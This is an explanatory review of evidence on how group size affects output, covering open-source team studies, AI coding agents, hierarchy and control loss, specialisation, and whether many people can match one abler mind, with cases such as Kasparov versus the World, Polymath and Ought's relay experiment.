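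In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and his co-workers reported the opposite result from 58 popular projects with more than 50 developers. They counted everyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output by the number of characters changed. According to Maillart and Sornette's reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), weekly output per team member fell as team size to the power of −0.86, so total output grew only as team size to the power of 0.14, and doubling the team added about 10%. This count includes many people who hardly take part, but output per member still fell with team size when Scholtes's team left out everyone with only one commit.

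Maillart and Sornette objected that averages are misleading when a few developers do most of the work. They also suggested that the two studies had different results because Scholtes had deliberately chosen large projects, whereas most of their own had fewer than 50 contributors.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested whether the choice of projects explained the two teams' conflicting results by applying each team's method to the other's projects. Each method mostly gave the same result as before. Using Sornette's method, they still found that output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and using Scholtes's method, they found that it grew more slowly in 130 of Sornette's 159.

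Gut and Goldman then found a bias in each method. Sornette's team had apparently discarded every period in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removed many of the weakest relationships and raised the average exponent. Scholtes's team had included each project's first days on GitHub, the website that hosts the code. A small founding team often uploads code it wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extraordinarily productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected for both problems, the methods still disagreed. Output grew more than proportionally with team size in about 85% of all the projects under Sornette's method and about 37% under Scholtes's. Part of the remaining gap may come from the definition of a team, because one method counts the people active in a given week and the other counts everyone who contributed in the past ten months.

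### What doubling a team adds

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to settle the matter with a better sample, though Scholtes was a co-author, so this was not an independent test. Most projects on GitHub are tiny, and a random sample would include few large teams, so Gote and colleagues drew projects from ten size classes. The final sample had 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 developers. They measured output in eight ways, including commits, changed lines of code and changes in the number of functions. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures.

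The decline was much smaller than the collapse in the communication model. According to the study's exponents, a team twice as large produced 13% to 21% less per person, and therefore 58% to 74% more in total. If the exponent for changed lines of code holds across the whole range, a team of 1,000 changes about 24 times as many lines as a team of ten. The study compared different projects, so it does not show what would happen if one of them grew. Team size alone explained no more than 11% of the variation in output per person, so it is a poor predictor of output per person in any single project.

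Gote's team also reported a larger decline, of 22% to 30% per person with each doubling of team size, among teams whose members edit the code of equally many colleagues and edit other people's code equally often. According to the paper, the difference between the two figures helps explain why studies conflict. Developers who edit the code of many colleagues tend to be more productive, and in small projects the number of such colleagues grows with the team. A study that ignores this may find that larger teams are more productive per person, even though productivity falls with size among teams that collaborate in the same way. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The smaller decline is more appropriate for a forecast because it includes the benefit of size that arises if a larger team gives its members more of other people's work to build on.

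The same data contradict the assumption that everyone has a link with everyone else. The number of colleagues whose code a developer edits rises with team size up to about 50 people and then levels off. Output per person is still lower in large projects, even though their members evidently do not have to deal with everyone. One reason may be that developers are less productive when they edit other people's code, a result that Gote and colleagues cite from *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019).

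*Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the central analysis on ten projects, using four programs to extract the data. Output per person fell with team size every time, but how steeply it fell depended strongly on how output was measured. When it was measured in commits, the exponent was about −0.5, so doubling the team still raised total output by about 40%. When it was measured by how much mental effort a change requires, the exponent was about −1.1, which would mean that total output did not grow at all. Ten projects are too few to put much weight on the −1.1 estimate.

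Small teams may be an exception. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than team size, although the effect weakened above ten people. Productivity was highest when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally. Murić's team calculated an effective team size, which is lower when the work is shared less evenly. If one person on a team of ten does 91% of the work and the others do 1% each, the effective size is about 1.6. The benefit of having ten people on such a team is quite different from the benefit when all ten share the work equally.

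The evidence therefore supports Brooks's reasoning about coordination better than his claim that adding people to a late project makes it later. In most of these data, larger teams produce more in total but less per person, as did the teams of up to 32 people that mapped typhoon damage.

### Teams that use AI coding tools

Programmers can now direct AI agents that write and test code with little supervision, which could change the best size for a team. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of one experienced engineer who worked on a company's existing software with several agents in the roles of a development team. Working alone avoids having to coordinate with teammates, but it normally means doing without specialists and colleagues to review the code, a gap the agents were meant to fill. A single case can show that this is feasible, but not how often it would succeed.

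*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an "AI-era Brooks's Law" in which agents make large teams less efficient. Agents raise each person's output, but this gives colleagues more work to fit together with their own, which raises the cost of each link. In the communication model, suppose that half of the 2% cost per link grows in proportion to a person's output, and that agents make everyone ten times as productive. The cost per link then rises to 11%, and the best team size falls from about 25 people to five. Those five do as much work as 28 people working separately without agents, so the best possible team's output only slightly more than doubles.

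These numbers are only an illustration. The paper itself predicts that five engineers with the best agents can match fifty without them, but this result is theoretical. It also depends on people continuing to do the integration. If agents took over that work, the cost per link might fall instead.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) summarises mixed survey results from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. In 2024, teams that used more AI delivered software less well and less stably. In 2025, such teams delivered more software, but still less stably. DORA concluded that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. The surveys record only associations, so the change between the two years could reflect differences in which teams adopted AI.

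The instability matters because faster coding leaves more code to check. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated teams of people and agents and compared their total costs. The mixed teams could reach speeds that people alone could not, but the agents were worth their cost only if they were capable enough. Bugs that reached users were the largest expense, ahead of salaries and agents, even though the cheapest teams had spent heavily on quality assurance. Brooks had reserved half of the schedule for testing when people wrote all the code themselves.

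## Organising a large group: hierarchy, modules and what they lose

If all 10,000 people in an organisation had to stay in touch with one another, they would maintain about 50 million links. Most companies, armies and ministries of that size instead use a reporting tree, in which everyone except the head has one superior. A tree of *n* people has *n* − 1 links, so 10,000 people need only 9,999.

If each link again takes a share *c* of both people's time, then:

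average share of time spent on links = 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Suppose people in a hierarchy coordinate only with their superior and direct subordinates, and each of these links takes a share *c* of the working week. The average person then spends less than 2*c* on coordination, however large the group. When *c* is 2%, the average is under 4%, whether the hierarchy has a hundred people or a million. A manager with one superior and seven subordinates spends 16%. In a team where everyone talks to everyone, coordination time per person grows with the team until it leaves no time for other work. A hierarchy avoids this by cutting nearly all direct contact between members.

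### Delay, overload and distortion

Suppose every manager has seven subordinates. Five ranks then hold 2,801 people and six hold 19,608, so an organisation of 10,000 needs six ranks, and an order from the head is handed down five times to reach the bottom. Two bottom-rank workers in the same building are ten handovers apart if the head is their only common superior. If each handover takes a working day, a question from one to the other takes two weeks to arrive.

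The head also has no more time than anyone else. If every manager condenses seven one-page reports into one page, the head reads seven pages, each covering about 1,400 people. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) derives the chain of command from this shortage of time. A firm's owners have authority over every decision but can't make them all, so they delegate to subordinates, who delegate further for the same reason.

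Economists have studied distortion more than any other coordination cost. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson argued that it ultimately limits how large a firm can grow. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's picture, and what began as an owl ended as recognisably a cat.

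Williamson defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every handover, the fraction that survives a hierarchy with *n* ranks is:

overall control = α^(*n* − 1)

If 90% of the head's intentions survive each handover between ranks, 59% reach the bottom of a six-rank organisation. Adding a rank still increases total output 6.3-fold, because there are seven times as many production workers, each 90% as useful to the head as before. Wages limit the organisation's size because they rise at least sevenfold.

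For example, suppose a perfectly directed production worker brings in twice their wage, after other costs, and each rank earns one and a half times as much as the rank below. In Williamson's formula, profit at 90% control is highest with five ranks, or 2,801 people, and a sixth rank causes a loss. At 95% control, the best size is nine ranks, or about 6.7 million people. The model gives a reason why firms should have a size limit, but finding that limit requires measuring α very precisely.

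A flatter tree has fewer handovers. With 22 subordinates per manager, four ranks are enough for 10,000 people, and if 90% of an instruction survives each handover, 73% reaches the bottom rank. But each manager then has less time for each subordinate, so less may survive each handover. If the share falls below about 84%, the flatter tree does worse than a six-rank tree that stays at 90%. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against the cost of slow decisions and concludes that managers lower down should have more subordinates than those near the top.

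Other economists disputed whether losses accumulate as Williamson assumed. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that Marris and Mueller built a model in which effective monitoring lets firms grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. The paper rejects the model because no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true when an instruction passes down a single chain, but the head of a firm can also publish an order to the whole staff or visit the factory. If two independent routes each deliver 59% of an instruction, and workers can tell a true version from a garbled one, 83% of the instruction gets through.

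Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a manager with a slightly false picture asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make the picture worse. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs within 100 rounds of decisions, and later in the other two. But control never collapsed in an earlier version, in which the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions. It collapsed only after they made poor questions do disproportionate harm. They based this change on experiments in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them, but they assumed the size of the effect. They accept that the model proves nothing by itself.

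Routing communication through a few people can even help a group. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, had 1,620 people solve a murder mystery in seven kinds of network. Early clues pointed to the wrong suspect, and the decisive ones became available only later. Centralised networks were better at abandoning the wrong answer. People at the edge had little contact with one another, so they felt less pressure to agree, while those at the centre could pick up a good idea from the edge and spread it. The advantage disappeared when people at the centre influenced those at the edge but did not hear back from them. A hierarchy whose leaders send orders down but ignore reports from below would therefore lose this benefit.

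### Problems that split and problems that do not

A hierarchy works best when people mostly need contact with those close to them in it. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behaviour.

His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature in each room evens out within hours, but differences between rooms last for days. After the first few hours, an observer needs only one thermometer per room. Departmental boundaries work like the walls between rooms. A sales department can plan around the factory's monthly output without knowing who runs which machine.

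Splitting work into stable parts also protects it from interruptions. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One loses the entire unfinished watch whenever the telephone rings, while the other builds sub-assemblies of ten pieces and loses only the sub-assembly in hand. With a 1% chance of interruption at each piece, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 2,000 times.

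Splitting a problem into parts that can be solved separately helps much more than sharing the work among more people, but it requires a way to tell that one part is right before the others are finished. Suppose a safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. If a faulty lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, a burglar needs about 500 trials, and ten burglars could take one dial each. Without the clicks, the search takes about fifty billion billion trials. Ten thousand burglars who shared these out perfectly, each making one trial per second, would still need about 160 million years.

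Most real problems have parts that are neither fully independent nor fully interdependent. Suppose that each change a department makes forces an average of *r* further changes in other departments. One change then leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) changes in total, including the first, which is 1.25 if *r* is 0.2 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the revisions never settle. An organisation can give the tightly linked parts to a single team, but only if the team can handle them all. It can also fix in advance how the parts must fit together, but this rules out any better design in which they would fit together differently.

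Simon recognised that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought such systems were common in nature and society because systems with stable parts have time to develop. This explains why so many organisations consist of departments, but their next problem may not divide along the same lines.

### How far specialisation can go

Dividing a problem allows people to specialise. Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation, since a village can't support a heart surgeon. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of combining specialists is more often the limit in modern economies. They write net output per member as:

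*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

*B* is the benefit of specialisation, which grows with the number of specialists *n* and with general knowledge *H*. *C* is the coordination cost per member. A team is the best size when adding one more specialist would raise *C* as much as *B*.

Suppose the benefit per member, *B*, is 10√*n* and the coordination cost per member, *C*, is *n*/2, where *n* is the team size. One person working alone produces 9.5. Output per member peaks at 50 in a team of 100 and falls to zero in a team of 400, where the coordination cost equals the benefit. Halving the coordination cost raises the best team size from 100 to 400 and output per member from 50 to 100. At the original coordination cost, a 20% increase in *B* from better knowledge raises the best size from 100 to 144. Becker and Murphy use this effect of knowledge to explain why specialisation has grown along with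 science. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States in recent decades.

Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Specialisation is more common for cancer and liver disease, where diagnosis and treatment require a great deal of knowledge. These examples are persuasive, but Becker and Murphy do not measure the coordination cost, *C*, directly. Without an independent measure, one could explain any degree of specialisation by assuming a suitable value of *C*.

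The economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that hierarchies exist to make good use of scarce knowledge. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, review the theory and the evidence for it. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who passes the hardest ones further up. If each question takes a share *h* of a manager's time, and workers can solve a fraction *F* of their problems themselves, a manager can support *n* workers as long as:

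*h* × *n* × (1 − *F*) ≤ 1

If *h* is 0.1 and *F* is 80%, one expert can support 50 workers. If middle managers solve three quarters of the questions, only 5% of all problems reach the expert, who can then support 200 workers with four middle managers. To support 10,000 workers, the expert could take on only one problem in a thousand.

In a hierarchy where workers pass up only the problems they can't solve, far fewer messages can be distorted than in one run by detailed orders, because most problems stay at the rank where they arise. However, this depends on workers noticing when they can't solve a problem. It also applies the expert's knowledge more widely but doesn't add to it.

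The best evidence for the theory comes from 553,125 yearly observations of French manufacturing firms between 2002 and 2007. Firms that grew substantially tended to add a layer of management, and average wages in their existing layers then fell. When firms grew without adding a layer, those wages rose. The theory predicts this if new managers take over the harder problems and the people below them need to know less. However, the study used wages to measure knowledge, and wages also depend on things like bargaining power.

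In a survey of about 1,000 firms, network technology was associated with more decisions being made at the centre, while systems that gave workers and plant managers better information were associated with more being made lower down. Easier communication can therefore strengthen a hierarchy, because it lets an expert answer more questions.

### When members want different things

The discussion so far has assumed that all members are trying to do the same job. Pilgrim and colleagues treat conflicting motives as a separate problem from coordination. The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Becker and Murphy's *C* includes both, covering shirking and attempts to extract a larger share of the proceeds as well as honest misunderstandings.

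In a team that shares its earnings equally, a member whose extra work would bring in €100 receives €10 of it if the team has ten people, but only 10 cents if it has a thousand. Clearer instructions don't strengthen this incentive. The team needs a way to see and reward what each person contributes, which is harder when the result depends on everyone's work at once. When it does, a member can also hold out for more money just before the deadline, when the others' work is worthless without theirs.

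Members may also hide what they know. A department head who admits to having spare staff may lose them, so the head office hears that every department is overworked. Faster reporting would not correct these false figures. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders can't lower the price they pay by understating what an item is worth to them, and they risk losing the auction. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational foundations of the human world* that such schemes need a trusted central authority to collect the answers and apply the rule.

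Computer scientists have also proved limits on agreement among unreliable members. If messages arrive on a known schedule, a group of 100 can guarantee agreement with up to 33 members who behave arbitrarily or lie. If messages can take any length of time, no procedure without an element of chance can guarantee agreement with even one faulty member. These results concern worst-case guarantees, and a committee with one dishonest member will usually still reach a decision.

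Self-interest doesn't always harm the group. Traders who care only about their own profit help a market find prices. Animals that prefer different routes often compromise when the difference is small, and follow a leader or split up when it is large. A company can also split, for instance by selling a division whose aims no longer fit those of the rest.

### Societies that reorganise as they grow

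In Williamson's model, an organisation adds ranks without changing how it works. Hamilton and colleagues object to this kind of extrapolation. They argue that growing societies "repeatedly reorganize how they compute", changing their institutions, channels of communication and division of labour. They compare this to non-uniform computation in computer science, where the procedure may differ for each size of problem. Computer scientists have also shown how redundancy can be used to detect garbled messages, and how a circuit can be reliable even if some of its components are not. Both results suggest that losses need not accumulate down a chain.

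The historical evidence comes from earlier research. Hunter-gatherer groups of a few dozen people had little hierarchy, farming communities of hundreds often had two levels, city-states of thousands needed many more, and modern states have deep bureaucracies with specialised agencies. Larger cities also produce more economic output and innovation per person than smaller ones.

Societies have grown far beyond the size at which everyone can deal with everyone, and they changed their structure as they grew. This is weaker evidence that they became better at solving problems. Control-loss theory also predicts that larger organisations will have more ranks, so finding more tiers doesn't favour either view. Large cities may be more productive partly because capable people move there, and a city is not an organisation working on one problem. The paper is a research agenda with no new data or formal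 model, and one of its open questions is when reorganising brings a computational benefit.

It does cite one simulation relevant to the choice of structure. The researchers modelled governing as a search for decisions that satisfy many constraints at once, and compared structures ranging from centralised to fully distributed. Small, overlapping groups that made specific decisions and shared information found solutions efficiently. This supports a structure between the two extremes, at least in an artificial society.

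### Choosing a structure, and noticing when it has been outgrown

A flat team suits work in which each person's part affects everyone else's, such as the first design of a new product. In a simple model where everyone talks to everyone, adding another member stops increasing output once people spend about half their week keeping one another informed. A team that reaches this point has outgrown the flat structure. Before then, its members will probably notice that they keep reopening decisions because somebody missed a meeting.

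A hierarchy is better when most problems are routine and a few need rare expertise, or when many people must follow one plan. The clearest sign of trouble is a growing queue at the top. In the example with 200 workers, if the share of problems that reach the expert rises from 5% to 6%, the expert gets 48 hours of questions in a 40-hour week. Distortion is harder for the head to notice because everyone in the chain may believe they passed the message on correctly. The head can check for it by asking people at the bottom what the current priorities are and comparing their answers with the original instruction.

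*The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) quotes Ronald Coase's test for choosing between a firm and a market, which is whether organising a transaction inside the firm costs less than buying the same thing outside. Markets do well with goods that buyers can judge and value separately. When the value of one item depends on which others come with it, the market may need a price for every combination, and 30 items can form over a billion combinations. A firm does better to make a component itself when it spends more on negotiating with suppliers, checking their work and resolving disputes than it would on managing the work in-house. The same test favours outsourcing a department that costs more to run than an outside supplier would charge.

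Independent modules suit problems that are nearly decomposable, provided someone can test each part before the whole is finished. If changes elsewhere keep forcing teams to redo their work, the boundaries are in the wrong place or the problem doesn't split. A manager can find out which by recording where each forced change came from. If most come from one neighbouring team, merging the two may be enough. If they come from everywhere, redrawing the boundaries won't help much, and the core of the problem has to go to a group small enough to work it out together.

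## Whether many people can match one abler mind

Some problems have a core that nobody knows how to divide, and reorganising a group does little to help it solve them. People often argue that a large group can solve such a problem barely better than its most capable member could alone. If so, a group could do far more work than any one person and still be unable to solve a problem that a single, sufficiently capable mind could.

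The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some problems may require one big brain, in an Arbital article that contrasts airliner design with Go. He thinks corporations range from below human level to the level of a very able person on tasks that employees can't do in parallel. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can combine many people's knowledge into a good forecast, but he knows of no method that combines strategic skill in the same way. One obstacle is that colleagues have to put their thoughts into words, while the parts of a single brain exchange information much more freely.

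AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking on a qualitatively higher level. In Bostrom's terms, such a group would have quantity without quality. The conclusion of this thought experiment depends heavily on what "average" means. If every physicist has exactly average ability, the group includes nobody exceptional, but ten thousand drawn at random from the profession might include someone close to Einstein's level.

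Hiring specialists widens the range of subjects a group understands, but doesn't necessarily make the group better at each one. A rocket company with experts on engines, aerodynamics and electronics knows more than any one engineer, but its engines will be only as good as its engine experts can make them. The group must also recognise its members' good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, and the move helped it win the game. If one member of a committee choosing the moves had proposed it, the others would probably have voted it down.

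Still, people who think together can catch one another's mistakes, which may lift a group above its best member. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four worked on logic and word problems. Most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them, though nobody solved the last two problems. In a 1938 experiment by Thorndike, groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction, since solvers can work on different clues, while someone making a crossword must choose words that fit all the words they cross.

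### How able the best member is likely to be

Even if a group can do no better than its best member, a larger random group is likely to have an abler one. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations above the mean. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of people below level *x*, and φ(*x*) the height of the curve there. The chance that all *n* members of a random group are below *x* is Φ(*x*)^*n*, which gives:

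expected level of the best member = ∫ *x* × *n* × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1) d*x*

| People | Best member, in standard deviations above the mean | The same on an IQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 173 |

(The highest IQ figures are only illustrative, because too few people score that high for anyone to calibrate a test.)

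The best of 1,000 people is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million is only about 1.6 standard deviations higher. A person seven standard deviations above the mean would turn up about once in 800 billion people, roughly a hundred times the number now alive. A talent search can therefore find the most able people alive, but it is unlikely to find anyone that far above the mean.

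The table gives a person's rank but doesn't measure the value of their work. If only the most able physicist in a million can solve a certain problem, finding that person is worth more than hiring any number of slightly less able physicists. Achievement may also be much more unequal than a bell curve suggests, in which case a wider search would bring a larger benefit.

But the search has to identify the right person. If scores on a selection test have a correlation of *r* with true ability, the top scorer's expected ability is only *r* times the figure in the table. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among a million people is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in ability, slightly below the most able person in a random group of a hundred.

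The same calculation applies to a group that collects many ideas and picks one. As in averaging, correlation between members causes a further loss. If the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of ρ, the gain from choosing the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2. A group that wants better ideas may therefore gain more from improving its judgment or consulting people with different training than from asking more people.

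### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky supports his argument with Garry Kasparov's famous 1999 chess game against the World. Kasparov, the world champion, played White against everyone on the internet who wanted to vote on Black's moves. The physicist Michael Nielsen draws the opposite conclusion from the game. In *Kasparov versus the World*, he writes that large groups can solve creative problems "well beyond the reach of any of them alone".

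Microsoft organised the match and appointed four coaches aged 14 to 19, all among the strongest players of their age. According to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), people could vote for a coach's suggestion or a move of their own, and the move with the most votes was played. Kasparov's move and the coaches' recommendations appeared at three in the afternoon, and people could vote until nine the next morning (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999).

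Very few of the people who followed the game influenced it much. Microsoft counted more than 3 million visitors from over 75 countries. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000 and reports that 90–95% of them saw only the coaches' moves. The others met on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Many voters knew little about chess, and on one turn 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

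Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the analysts with the voters. The other coaches showed little interest in the bulletin board, but Krush collected its best ideas and consulted several grandmasters. She kept a public tree of possible moves, replies and refutations, so people didn't waste time on lines that others had already ruled out. From move 10 to move 50, the World played her recommendation every time.

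Some of the ideas were Krush's own, but she wrote that her name was in some respects a pseudonym for the bulletin board. She found the World's surprising tenth move, which Kasparov later called an important contribution to chess. The eighteenth move came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the match. (Kasparov held a rival title.) A poster called "Yasha" first suggested the twenty-sixth move, and the grandmaster Ron Henley spent a night checking the variations that worried Krush.

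The game was close until late. Kasparov said the balance swung decisively in his favour only after move 51, when the coordination behind the World's moves was already breaking down. On that turn an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and several people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, but one team member then supplied 5% of the votes for a bad move. On the next turn, the move backed by two other coaches narrowly beat Krush's.

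Marko and Haworth identify move 54 as the decisive mistake and report that another move seems to have led to a draw. Even after the mistake, Kasparov could have needed 83 more moves to force checkmate, and his first analysis after the game missed the winning method. On move 58, a delayed email kept Krush's recommendation off the website, and voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Ken Regan, one of the team's strongest analysts, argued soon afterwards in online notes titled *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* that Krush's move would have drawn, but Marko and Haworth's later account treats the position as already lost at move 58. The World resigned after 62 moves.

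Kasparov's win is weak evidence that many minds cannot match one, mainly because he could read the World's public discussion. Nielsen reports that Kasparov used this advantage extensively. He could see which plans his opponents were considering and use their analysis to improve his own, so the World might have done better if it had planned in secret. Kasparov also had advice from other strong players and help from chess programs, so he was not playing alone.

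The close game is also weak evidence for Nielsen's conclusion. A chess player who commented on his essay pointed out that allowing a day per move shrinks a great player's advantage, because weaker players can consult books and move the pieces around while they think. The commenter put Kasparov's rating about 150 points above Khalifman's and 300 to 400 above Krush's. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 150 points lower scores about 30%, counting a draw as half a win. Khalifman alone might well have given Kasparov a close game, especially at a day per move. Nobody tested this, so the match doesn't show how much better the World played than its best member would have played alone.

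The World's 1999 game against Kasparov shows how much the method of combining people mattered. The World had lost badly in an earlier internet match against the former champion Anatoly Karpov, and Nielsen attributes the difference to better coordination in 1999. The two games had different opponents, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the end of the Kasparov game also suggests that coordination mattered. The World played worse when voters stopped following its most careful analysis, even though the number of people had not fallen.

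### Mathematics in the comments section

A 2009 mathematics project is better evidence that many people can match one abler mind, because its participants chose a problem that seemed hard to divide. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, asked whether readers of his blog could solve a problem "that does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" just by posting comments. He called the experiment Polymath.

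Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. According to the theorem, if you mark a fixed share of the squares, say 1%, you must complete a line once the board has enough dimensions, wherever you place the marks. Mathematicians already had a long and complex proof. Gowers wanted an elementary one for boards three squares wide, which he hoped would lead to new ideas.

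The first replies came from a mathematician in British Columbia, a high-school teacher in Arizona and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Within six weeks the contributors had found a proof, according to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*. It also worked for boards of any width, which Gowers called "a huge surprise".

Reports differ on how many people took part. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reports more than two dozen people and 800 substantive comments totaling 170,000 words. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet* counts over 40 contributors to a discussion that had spread to Tao's blog. Nielsen found more than 1,000 mathematical comments on the two blogs, but only 11 registered and some anonymous contributors to the project's wiki. By these counts, an invitation open to the whole internet drew only a few dozen people.

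Polymath contradicts the strongest version of the argument for one abler mind, that extra people don't help at all with a problem that can't be divided. The contributors built on one another's half-formed ideas and finished in only six weeks. But the project doesn't show that the group could do something its best members couldn't, because Gowers and Tao took part throughout and nobody knows what either could have done alone in that time. Another mathematician, Tim Austin, soon released a further proof of his own, although he described Polymath's work as crucial to it. His proof makes it harder to argue that the problem was too big for one person, but his reliance on Polymath suggests that one person did better with the group's earlier work to build on.

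The project also worked partly as a talent search. Gowers did not have to decide in advance who could help, because readers with useful ideas volunteered them. In mathematics, others can check whether an idea works, so a schoolteacher's correct observation is as useful as a professor's.

### Ten minutes each

Polymath's contributors could spend weeks learning the problem. Some people hope that contributors wouldn't need that time if an organisation broke a hard problem into pieces small enough for people who know nothing about the rest. A commenter under AISafety.info's article suggested that a sufficiently clever arrangement of ordinary minds could imitate a greater one.

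Ought, a research organisation, studied this idea under the name factored cognition. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and the previous players' notes and code, add something useful, and hand over to someone new to the puzzle. One person working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

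The players in Ought's relay experiment started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. The time was spread unevenly, and 15 puzzles never had more than five players. Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and its players had little practice, so the low score doesn't prove that relays must fail.

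Some players used up their turn reading a ten-page document. The longest chain, of 41 people, made substantial progress on its puzzle but never got the answer, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. No player had enough time to understand the program and find the mistake. Players did best when the person before them had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

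Longer turns would matter more than additional players. Suppose a puzzle takes one person an hour, and each new player spends six of their ten minutes catching up. The relay then needs 15 players and two and a half hours. If catching up takes all ten minutes, no number of players will finish the puzzle. Only longer turns, better notes or smaller pieces would help.

The relay mostly tested handovers, since every player could see the full puzzle. Ought later built software for dividing questions into a tree of separate sub-questions, which is closer to the original idea. But somebody has to choose the sub-questions, and for a problem like general relativity, finding the right ones may be most of the work. Organisation can let most members contribute without understanding the whole problem, but so far someone has still had to understand it.

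### What groups inherit

Some writers reject the comparison between a group and an unaided human mind. Benthall, in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, counts an organisation's computers and software as part of it. He argues that organisations have preferences that economists can model, have a great deal of power to satisfy them, and work to make themselves smarter. He concludes that self-improving intelligences above the human level already exist.

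Companies improve themselves by hiring better people, buying better software and changing their procedures. Yudkowsky objects that they can't change their most important component, because a company runs mostly on human brains and no reorganisation alters how those brains work. He adds that extremely few companies have even tried internal prediction markets, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass their managers. Benthall's wider definition partly answers Yudkowsky's main objection, since a firm can replace its computers every few years. But if most of the improvement comes from the computers, it is weak evidence of what adding people can achieve.

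The economist Robin Hanson argues that ability lies in the wider economy rather than in single organisations. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he discusses Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build better tools still. Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. If a few brilliant insights were enough to put a team far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's should have got there. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

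Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have saved Engelbart's project. Most tools need thousands of small improvements before they work well, usually from a large community of builders and users. On this view, even a genius with the right idea has to wait for that community's work. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up the making of the next tools, and that a mind able to improve itself would not have this problem. The example supports Hanson's view about small groups of people, but it doesn't show what would happen if each improvement did much more to speed up the next.

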